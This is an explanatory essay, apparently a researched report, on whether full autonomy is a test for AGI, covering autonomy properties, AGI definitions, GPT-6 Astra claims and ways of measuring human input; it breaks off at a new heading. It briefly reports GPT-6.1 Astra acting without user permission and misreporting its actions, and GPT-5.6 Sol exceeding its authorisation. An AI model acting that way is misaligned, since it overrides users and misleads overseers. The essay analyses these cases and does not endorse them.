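# Full autonomy as a test for artificial general intelligence

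## What full autonomy means and why it is linked to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike software that does one job well. An AI system would be fully autonomous if it needed no human instructions, correction or maintenance and could improve without human input. Some people treat full autonomy as the test for AGI. They think a system that still depends on people is not generally intelligent, however good its work. Others hold that autonomy and intelligence are separate properties. Still others care about full autonomy mainly as a sign of takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI is doing the work of improving AI.

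The disagreement matters more now that prominent people say AGI is here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone judging such a claim will meet the argument that the system is AGI because it works without people, and the opposing argument that it isn't AGI because it doesn't.

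The first argument holds that independence is sufficient for general intelligence, and a thermostat is close to a counterexample. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) grants the thermostat "an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness" within its tiny task. A defender can reply that a thermostat does not improve itself and so is not *fully* autonomous. Bacteria are a stronger counterexample, because they need nothing from us and their lineages adapt over generations, yet nobody calls them generally intelligent. The second argument, that independence is necessary for general intelligence, is much harder to dismiss.

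People can also easily confuse a lack of skill with a lack of independence. In November 2026, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, citing a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had worked it out with the company's model Claude, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there is still no car that drives itself everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. His objection is mostly about skill and how much training it takes. It would have been about autonomy if he had objected that a mathematician was steering Claude.

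### Models, agents and the people behind them

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models learned to do this through training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, divides development into stages, all of which involve human labour. Developers and data workers collect, clean and label the training data. Others rate the model's answers so that further training can reward the good ones. The review describes this rating as highly labour-intensive, though machine-made data is reducing the load. Engineers then connect the model to other software, and after release they gather users' feedback and issue updates.

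A model that answers a question alone still depends on a great deal of earlier human work. Someone who says that a system "works without people" may mean during one task, during a year of operation, or from the first training run onward, and the claim is far stronger for the longer periods.

A model by itself only responds to prompts. An agent is a model that developers have set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software called a harness (or scaffolding) that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without written instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Any judgment of how independent an AI is therefore has to cover the model and its harness together.

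Agents are often described as autonomous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, calls them "systems that can act autonomously". But users usually set an agent's goal. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to a goal that someone else set, from strong autonomy, which is choosing the goal as well.

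The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes a recent, fairly advanced example of the weak kind in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment sales reps about coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It chose the product, the customers and the price, but the goal of starting a business to make money for Mollick was his.

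*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, who may be another AI agent. By that definition, an agent closely supervised by a second AI has little autonomy, even if no person is involved. In the argument about AGI, however, full autonomy refers to independence from people.

### Two lists, four properties

People who argue about full autonomy tend to use one of two lists. The first covers what a system needs from people, which is instructions, correction and maintenance. The second covers what a system can do for itself, which is direct, correct and improve itself. The first two items on each list correspond, but the third items differ because maintenance keeps performance level while improvement raises it. A data centre with a perfect repair crew and no researchers would run the same model at the same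 standard indefinitely, and a self-improving program would still stop when the power failed. There are therefore four properties to test: self-direction, self-correction, self-maintenance and self-improvement.

| What people supply | The property that would replace it | What happens if people stop and the property is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-direction: choosing what to do without human instructions | The system finishes its last order and sits idle |
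| Correction | Self-correction: finding and repairing one's own errors without a person pointing them out | Errors stay in the work and later steps build on them |
| Maintenance | Self-maintenance: keeping the software, hardware and power that one runs on working without human labour | Performance holds until something breaks |
| Improvement | Self-improvement: raising one's own capability, or that of a successor, above its earlier level | Performance stays where it was |

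Self-correction deals with mistakes in an agent's work, while self-maintenance deals with faults in the machinery that does the work. An agent that fixes a bug in a program it wrote has corrected itself, but it has not improved if it writes the same bug the next day. An extreme form of self-maintenance is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

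In ordinary discussion the four slide into one another. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk*, imagines an AI system in 2028 that chooses its own goals, soon earns its own money, works to reduce the failure rates of its components, and builds models to supervise itself. The story is coherent. But it moves through self-direction, self-maintenance and something close to self-correction in a few sentences, and a reader could easily come away thinking that each brings the next. (It also begins with a human instruction: the builders tell the system to choose its own goals.)

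A machine can run without hands-on repair and still not choose its own goals. A space probe can operate for decades without a mechanic, but people on Earth decide what it flies past and photographs. Even its upkeep depends partly on people, since its designers provided the backup parts and power source in advance and controllers can send new software. NASA still set the goals when it developed Remote Agent, a program that gave distant spacecraft more independence because a signal's round trip to Earth would have been too slow for urgent problems.

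A program for chess or Go can start from the rules alone, with no human games to copy, and become stronger than any human player by playing itself millions of times. This is a fairly pure form of self-improvement, but the program did not choose the game and will never switch to another on its own.

The third case is an adult who decides how to live but depends on farmers, shops and doctors to stay alive. This person has self-direction without self-maintenance, and we do not usually think the dependence makes them less autonomous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines human autonomy as the effective capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals, which does not require self-maintenance. Bradshaw and colleagues make a similar observation about a Navy SEAL, who seems a model of independence but relies heavily on his team, which in turn relies on the rest of the Navy.

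The thermostat regulates the room's temperature but lacks self-correction, because it cannot detect when its own sensor has drifted.

Bradshaw and colleagues used two senses of autonomy, where the table has four properties: self-sufficiency, the capability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) follows them in treating autonomy as continuous and having several dimensions. Bradshaw and colleagues also raise a problem with inferring dependence from behaviour. Early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed, but a failure would have cost so much that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Counting the commands from Earth would therefore have measured NASA's caution as well as the rovers' limits.

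The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. A system's tendency to act without people can itself make it unfit to work unsupervised. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and did not always report properly what it had done, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026).

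### Why people tie these properties to AGI

The link between full autonomy and AGI is partly historical. The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. People have to choose a narrow program's problem and rebuild the program when the problem changes. A general system would not need rebuilding, so independence from its makers came to seem like part of generality. Xu (2024) lists, among earlier descriptions of AGI, the idea that developers should not need to change a system's source code after deployment.

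That argument supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. A system that doesn't need rebuilding is independent in one sense, but it could still follow orders. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) want this kind of system. They describe AGI as "Work on Command", meaning that it does what people tell it to do and adapts to unfamiliar situations without comprehensive retraining.

Those who do make independence a condition often have only one property in mind, so two people can agree that "AGI must be autonomous" and mean different things. *Exploring Human-Machine Coexistence in Symmetrical Reality* (2026) requires that a machine generate its own tasks before it can reach AGI, which is self-direction. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes the view that AGI is "the point where you can trust the output without checking", which is about correction. *AI Must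 not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) links autonomous self-improvement to superintelligence, the level above AGI. OpenAI's charter includes the words "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI.

General intelligence has components that people conflate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Autonomy seems to be a third dimension. The scenarios in the 2026 study of causal attribution vary the AI's autonomy but not its generality. They do not prove that anyone could build such machines, but autonomy and generality can at least vary separately without contradiction.

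Full autonomy is also linked to AGI because of the possibility of takeoff. If AI systems could do AI research, each generation might help build a better one, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The technical name for this process is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. Companies disagree on when recursive self-improvement starts. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some count any AI contribution to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous improvement.

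### The two claims to judge

The *necessity claim* is that nothing is generally intelligent until it is fully autonomous. The *takeoff claim* is that full autonomy marks the start of takeoff. People often make both claims together, but they are logically independent.

Whether AGI requires full autonomy is a separate question from whether full autonomy would start a takeoff. Even if a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks but waits for orders counts as AGI, progress could still leap as soon as people drop out of AI research. And if AGI does require full autonomy, progress might still be slow after full autonomy arrives, if experiments take months and chip factories take years. Takeoff might also start earlier. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said in the ABC News article that improvement gets faster as AI does more of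 the work, because AI operates faster than people do. If he is right, the speed-up could be well under way while people still do a good part of the work, and full autonomy would be a late sign of takeoff.

The evidence for assessing the two claims also differs. What people mean by "general intelligence" is relevant to the necessity claim, as are cases such as the dependent adult. Rates of progress are relevant to the takeoff claim, and no definition of AGI will determine them.

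This suggests an order for judging the claims. Definitions come first because, as Infobae remarks, apparent disputes about facts here are usually disputes about definitions. The next step is to measure how much human input a system still needs, since "works without people" is a matter of degree. Self-direction, self-correction, self-maintenance and self-improvement then each need a separate test, because success at one is poor evidence of success at the others. After that, AI research should be examined separately, because it is the activity where a loss of human input would matter most for takeoff. Those results make it possible to assess the necessity claim and then the takeoff claim.

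## Which definitions of AGI require autonomy

Two of five prominent definitions of AGI require autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Aguirre (2025) defines it in *Keep the Future Human* as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The other three definitions do not require autonomy. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by performance and generality and puts autonomy on a separate scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten mental abilities that a system must have. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature, starts from a definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a human can.

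In the table below, "no" means that a system could lack the property and still count as AGI.

| Definition | Level a system must reach | Self-direction | Self-correction | Self-maintenance | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Choosing the means | Implied, since good work needs it | No | No |
| Aguirre | Top human experts, on roughly all intellectual tasks | Choosing the means, and probably the goals | Yes, since it needs no oversight | No | Learning new skills |
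| Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult, on most cognitive tasks | No | Judging how well it did | No | Learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | No | No | No | Storing new information |
| Chen and colleagues | An individual human, on almost all cognitive tasks | No | No | No | No |

### The definitions that require autonomy

OpenAI's 2018 charter does not define "highly autonomous". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which still quotes the charter's wording, takes the phrase to mean that the system can work without a human directing every action. That is weak autonomy, because a person still decides what work the system does. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work might well be able to improve its successor, since that work includes AI research.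 But a system that was poor at AI research could still qualify, because the definition requires it to outperform people only at "most" such work.

The charter gives no reason for its wording, but a definition based on work suits a document about who should benefit from AGI and how to build it safely. Morris and colleagues see an advantage in this definition, because people can measure economic value. They also see two problems. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. And a company might keep a capable system off the market for legal or ethical reasons, in which case its economic value would never show up.

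OpenAI's more recent statements haven't replaced the definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI. The only autonomy he mentions is that of OpenAI's users.

Aguirre reads the letters AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", and his definition is the strictest of the five. His "full AGI" does everything that the most capable people do, "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". He lists planning, originality and self-direction among the capabilities behind autonomy, and he describes self-direction as developing and pursuing one's own goals from internal motivation, which is strong autonomy. He is not entirely consistent, though. In a footnote he imagines agents that write a thesis or negotiate a contract for their user, and he says the user's role is to "tell it what to do".

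Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AGI, so he chose this definition to separate dangerous systems from useful ones. He argues that only humans currently combine the three properties, and that a machine that combined them could replace people wholesale. He would make the developers of such machines strictly liable for harm, even without proof of carelessness. Systems that lack one of the three properties could remain as tools under human control. His argument gives regulators a good reason to care about autonomy, but it does not show that a system without autonomy lacks general intelligence. His own table of AI types includes "partial" AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy".

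### The definitions that leave it out

Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance above "No AI". An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level can apply to a narrow or a general system. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people mean by AGI, and that OpenAI's definition is nearer to Exceptional.

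Their scale for autonomy describes how people and an AI system divide a task.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example from the paper | Performance likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
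| 3: Collaborator | A person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant, which did not yet exist | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

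The two scales are separate because better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and examiners will still need cars that people drive. They also want a definition to describe what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. If the definition required autonomy, an AGI would no longer qualify once a company added a button that a person had to press before each action.

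Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help as prerequisites for generality. Even their Level 5 AI, which they call "fully autonomous", knows when to consult humans, so it still needs some human input.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead objected that people keep moving the standard for AGI as machines improve. They wanted a fixed standard that anyone could check, so they based theirs on the tests psychologists use on people. It follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model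 from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

None of the ten areas directly tests independence. The reasoning tests include planning, but planning towards a specific goal. One of the memory tests checks whether a system remembers a user's corrections and keeps applying them, which is a different skill from noticing its own mistakes. Long-term memory storage does indirectly reflect dependence on people, because a model that can't retain what it learns needs someone to update it or supply the information again. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in that area.

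Chen and colleagues did not want to ask more of machines than we ask of each other. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like mind, and they hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence. They judge a machine as we judge other people, by what it says and the problems it solves.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a well-known objection to that approach in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could do any task that consists of typing, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only its programmers. The objection also applies to Morris and colleagues' definition, which is based on capabilities rather than the processes that produce them. It also shows why someone might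 care about human input even under a definition that ignores autonomy, because if people supplied all the answers in advance, the credit seems to belong to them.

### Why "autonomous" doesn't mean maintenance-free

No definition in the first table requires self-maintenance. Morris and colleagues don't require physical tasks for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills. Aguirre's full AGI can do any job people do mainly by computer or over the phone, which excludes replacing a failed cooling pump. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" could include such repairs, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests the company didn't mean physical work.

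This fits the everyday use of "autonomous". A car that drives itself is called autonomous even though people replace its tyres. A rare exception is the definition by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which requires that AI be able to carry on civilisation if people disappeared. Requiring AGI to need no maintenance sets a much higher standard than OpenAI's or Aguirre's definition, and neither definition supports it.

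### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The claims that Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made in September 2026 show why the choice of definition matters. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Brockman, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

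Huang declared three days later that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes that he also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units used to train Astra, so he was promoting his own product too. Brockman shared Huang's post, and Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as writing that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Because his statement could apply to any of three models, it is little evidence of what Astra can do. Business Standard adds that OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim AGI.

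Neither man defined AGI, so in an evaluation dated 10 September, AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. The society noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. It also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

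One of the tests on AGI Society's list comes from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, estimated that Astra might succeed on one or two.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

People most often cited Astra's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, in which the player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and reach it. The score compares how many actions a model and people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that this run used what it calls the provider adapter and cost about $19,000. The run with ARC Prize's standard harness scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000.

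The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the adapter, also kept Astra's private reasoning and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support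 the same conclusion.

Memory even seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard harness, which used maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the gap exaggerates the progress between the models.

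Which score to use depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with that harness. The score with the adapter better shows how Astra performs with the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

Neither score measures freedom from human input. To measure that, a tester would have to vary how much people help and see how far performance falls when they help less. Here the tester varied the model's memory, and neither harness includes a way for a person to help during play. The scores also don't measure how much work people did beforehand to design the games, build both harnesses and start the runs.

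ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the puzzles test, but here the term means working out what the game's designer counts as winning. Astra had no opportunity to decide that a puzzle was pointless and do something else. ARC Prize says that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, describes the test as measuring "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only part of general intelligence.

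### One model, five verdicts

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading language models were generally intelligent because they could hold a conversation and solve expert-level problems in several fields. By that standard, Huang was right that AGI had arrived, but it had arrived before Astra.

Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in their Emerging AGI category, so on their scale that kind of AGI existed by 2023. It seems plausible that Astra is Competent AGI, but nobody can confirm this from the paper, which proposes no set of tasks and no pass mark. Astra's autonomy level would be separate and would vary with the job. Asking it to summarise a report is Level 2 use, while handing over a long office task and only giving feedback is closer to Level 4.

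We can't tell whether Astra is an AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues without a new set of scores. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10% of the total. Long-term memory storage is also worth 10%, so if Astra scored zero there, as GPT-5 did, its total could not exceed 90%. The adapter's 99.9% doesn't show whether Astra can store long-term memories, because remembering the earlier moves of a game is much easier than retaining new knowledge permanently.

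Astra's results are mixed under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard observes that Astra comes closer to the autonomy requirement than the company's earlier models. OpenAI says Astra can update records, build a website or install software largely on its own once it has a goal. The evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work is weaker. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Because these scores don't compare Astra with human workers, they neither establish nor rule out that it outperforms them.

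Astra isn't AGI by Aguirre's definition, because nobody has shown that it matches top experts on roughly all intellectual tasks without oversight. If he also requires a system to choose its own goals, OpenAI has been training Astra away from meeting that requirement. Its research vice-president Amelia Glaese said the company took care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

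Such training makes Astra less independent but no less capable, much as NASA's caution kept its early rovers from doing all they could. If a definition of AGI requires strong autonomy, OpenAI could move a model further from AGI by making it more obedient. That result suits Aguirre, who wants companies to stop short of AGI, but it is odd if the term is meant to describe how intelligent a system is.

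## Measuring how much human input a system still needs

Measuring how much a system depends on people starts with listing what they supply. A spam filter can run for months without anyone operating it, but people wrote it, other people maintain its servers, and users correct it whenever they click "report spam."

### What to count

| Input | What people do | When they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Write, collect and label examples | Before the system runs, and again for each new model |
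| Reward signals | Rate answers, or write the tests that score them | During training |
| Harness design | Choose the agent's tools, memory and rules | Before the system runs, with later fixes |
| Prompts | Set the goal and supply background | At the start of a task, and often during it |
| Approvals | Permit or refuse an action | During a task |
| Error reports | Point out mistakes | During and after a task |
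| Repairs | Replace parts and restart crashed services | When something breaks |
| Power | Run the power stations and the grid | All the time |

Training data, reward signals and most of the harness are already in place when a system starts a job and, like an adult's schooling, can't be taken away afterward. Anyone measuring whether a running system needs people should therefore leave these inputs out of the count and report that they did. The inputs should be counted if the claim is that AI could produce its own successors without people, because a new model needs new training.

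*MatHarness* (2026), which describes AI agents for research on materials, makes a similar split with an equation:

H = H_cap + H_run

*MatHarness* divides human intervention, H, into H_cap, which builds up the system's abilities once, and H_run, which recurs on every run. In a study of alloys, people had to work out which hardware suited simulations of different sizes and add safeguards against shutting down the wrong processes on shared machines. They wrote each fix into instructions that the agents could reuse, so the human effort behind it, averaged over all runs, shrinks towards zero. *MatHarness* treats only H_run as a measure of continuing autonomy. That is fair if later studies resemble this one, but it overstates the system's autonomy if each new study needs its own "one-time" fixes.

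One measure is the number of human interventions. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the vendor Zafin's own software, counts how often a person had to steer, correct or guide an AI workflow. The average was 2.9 times per request and the median was 2. Requests on one of the two codebases took more rounds of work than requests on the other (9.4 against 6.7) but slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3), so longer jobs didn't always need more help. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) adjusts for the size of a job by dividing the number of compulsory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. Three checks give a rate of 0.3 for a job with 10 such decisions and 0.01 for a job with 300.

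A count of human interventions gives a routine click the same weight as a brilliant suggestion, and it depends on how the software involves people. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives an email listing ten jobs. The count is ten if a person has to approve each job, but only one if the person can vouch for the whole email at once. The agent is equally capable and does the same work either way.

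### The removal test

A better measure is how much the human input contributes. The removal test estimates this by comparing output with and without people:

loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

A loss of 100% means nothing gets done without people, a loss of 0% means their absence makes no difference, and a negative loss means output rises when they leave. The result depends on four choices, which the tester should fix in advance.

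One choice in designing such a test is which people to remove. The test in Ryan Greenblatt's post on software engineering, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), removes everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. That leaves most of the electricians who keep the data centre running. A system could do well on this test and still shut down within days if the electricians left too.

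The tester also has to choose how long people stay away, since an afternoon without them proves much less than a year.

The choice of activity matters because success in one is weak evidence of success in another. For example, AI might do AI research without human help while people still make all the chips.

Finally, the tester has to choose what output to measure. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. If the output is GDPval answers, the loss from removing the experts looks close to zero, but nobody has shown that this holds for everything their employers produce.

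Kolluri and colleagues ran experiments that come close to a small removal test. They studied agents that read emails, files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and blocks risky actions based on untrusted data unless a person approves them. The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task, from zero, where the agent works alone, to unlimited. If an agent completed 45% of tasks alone and 60% with unlimited approvals, removing the person would reduce the number of tasks completed by 1 − (45 ÷ 60), or 25%.

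Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of security by comparing secured agents that got no approvals with unsecured agents that in effect got unlimited ones. Their own measure is narrow, because it removes the person who approves actions but still relies on a person to write the task. It also assumes that people would approve every blocked action on a task the agent goes on to complete.

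*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller comparison, in which AI alone, people alone and mixed teams attempt the same AI research tasks. This is expensive because skilled researchers have to take part, and the result depends on how skilled they are. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, because clearly defined work that splits into parallel parts favours AI alone, while long and ambiguous problems favour mixed teams.

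Testers can also add help instead of removing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests letting an agent try a set of tasks alone and, if it misses a chosen pass rate, repeating the tests with more and more user involvement until it reaches that rate. This shows the least help the agent needs, which is useful to a buyer, but the removal test more directly checks the claim that a system works without people.

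### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the same idea in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence to define three thresholds for whole sectors of the economy. *Adequacy* is the first point at which machines alone could produce anything in a sector, so removing the people would cut output by less than 100%. *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

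Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Cotra expects that yields would fall by well over 90% without machines but by 100% without people, because a tractor doesn't plant a field unless someone directs it. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a chess program can do no better than defer to it on every move.

She applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. That makes six milestones, and she expects AI research to reach each threshold first.

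To illustrate the thresholds, imagine a research company whose people and AIs together produce 100 units of progress a year at each of three stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of people and AIs together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output without the people | 2 | 70 | 110 |
| Output without the AIs | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss from removing the people | 98% | 30% | −10% |
| Loss from removing the AIs | 40% | 80% | 80% |
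| Sum of the two losses | 138% | 110% | 70% |
| Highest threshold met | Adequacy | Parity | Supremacy |

At stage 1 the company's AIs literally work without people, but they get almost nothing done. The claim that AI research "no longer needs humans" would be true at this point in the sense of adequacy, but it would badly mislead people about the state of the company.

The losses don't sum to 100% because people and AIs usually make each other more productive, and that extra output disappears whichever side leaves. They would sum to 100% if people and AIs worked without affecting each other, like two crews picking apples in separate orchards.

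Let A be the output of the AIs alone, P the output of the people alone, and J the extra output from working together, so that A + P + J = 100. Removing the people reduces output by P + J, and removing the AIs reduces it by A + J. The two losses sum to A + P + 2J, which is 100 + J. At stage 1, J is 38, so the losses sum to 138%. At stage 3, J is −30 because the people hinder the AIs, so the losses sum to 70%.

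The symbols also simplify parity, because A + J is greater than P + J exactly when A is greater than P. Parity therefore means that the AIs alone would produce more than the people alone, but this definition doesn't specify which tools the people keep. Greenblatt's version compares firing all the people with returning to the AI of 2020, which is clearer than imagining a company with no software.

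Cotra had earlier used a single threshold for the full automation of AI research and development. In a January 2026 forecast on Planned Obsolescence, she counted this work as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a number she called "pretty arbitrary". Greenblatt's figure is a slowdown of about 5%, so a 15% slowdown would count as full automation by her standard but not by his.

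At stage 2, the invented company has reached parity but misses the 25% threshold, because removing the people would cut output by 30%. This fits Cotra's later remark that her threshold described systems somewhat better than parity. However, a company could also meet the threshold before reaching parity. If the AIs alone produced 80 and the people alone 90, removing the people would cut output by 20%, which is within the threshold, but removing the AIs would cut it by only 10%.

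Her "full automation" is also weaker than full autonomy. She imagined that human researchers would still set broad goals, each requiring several person-years of work, for thousands of AI agents with only weak autonomy.

### Scales based on oversight

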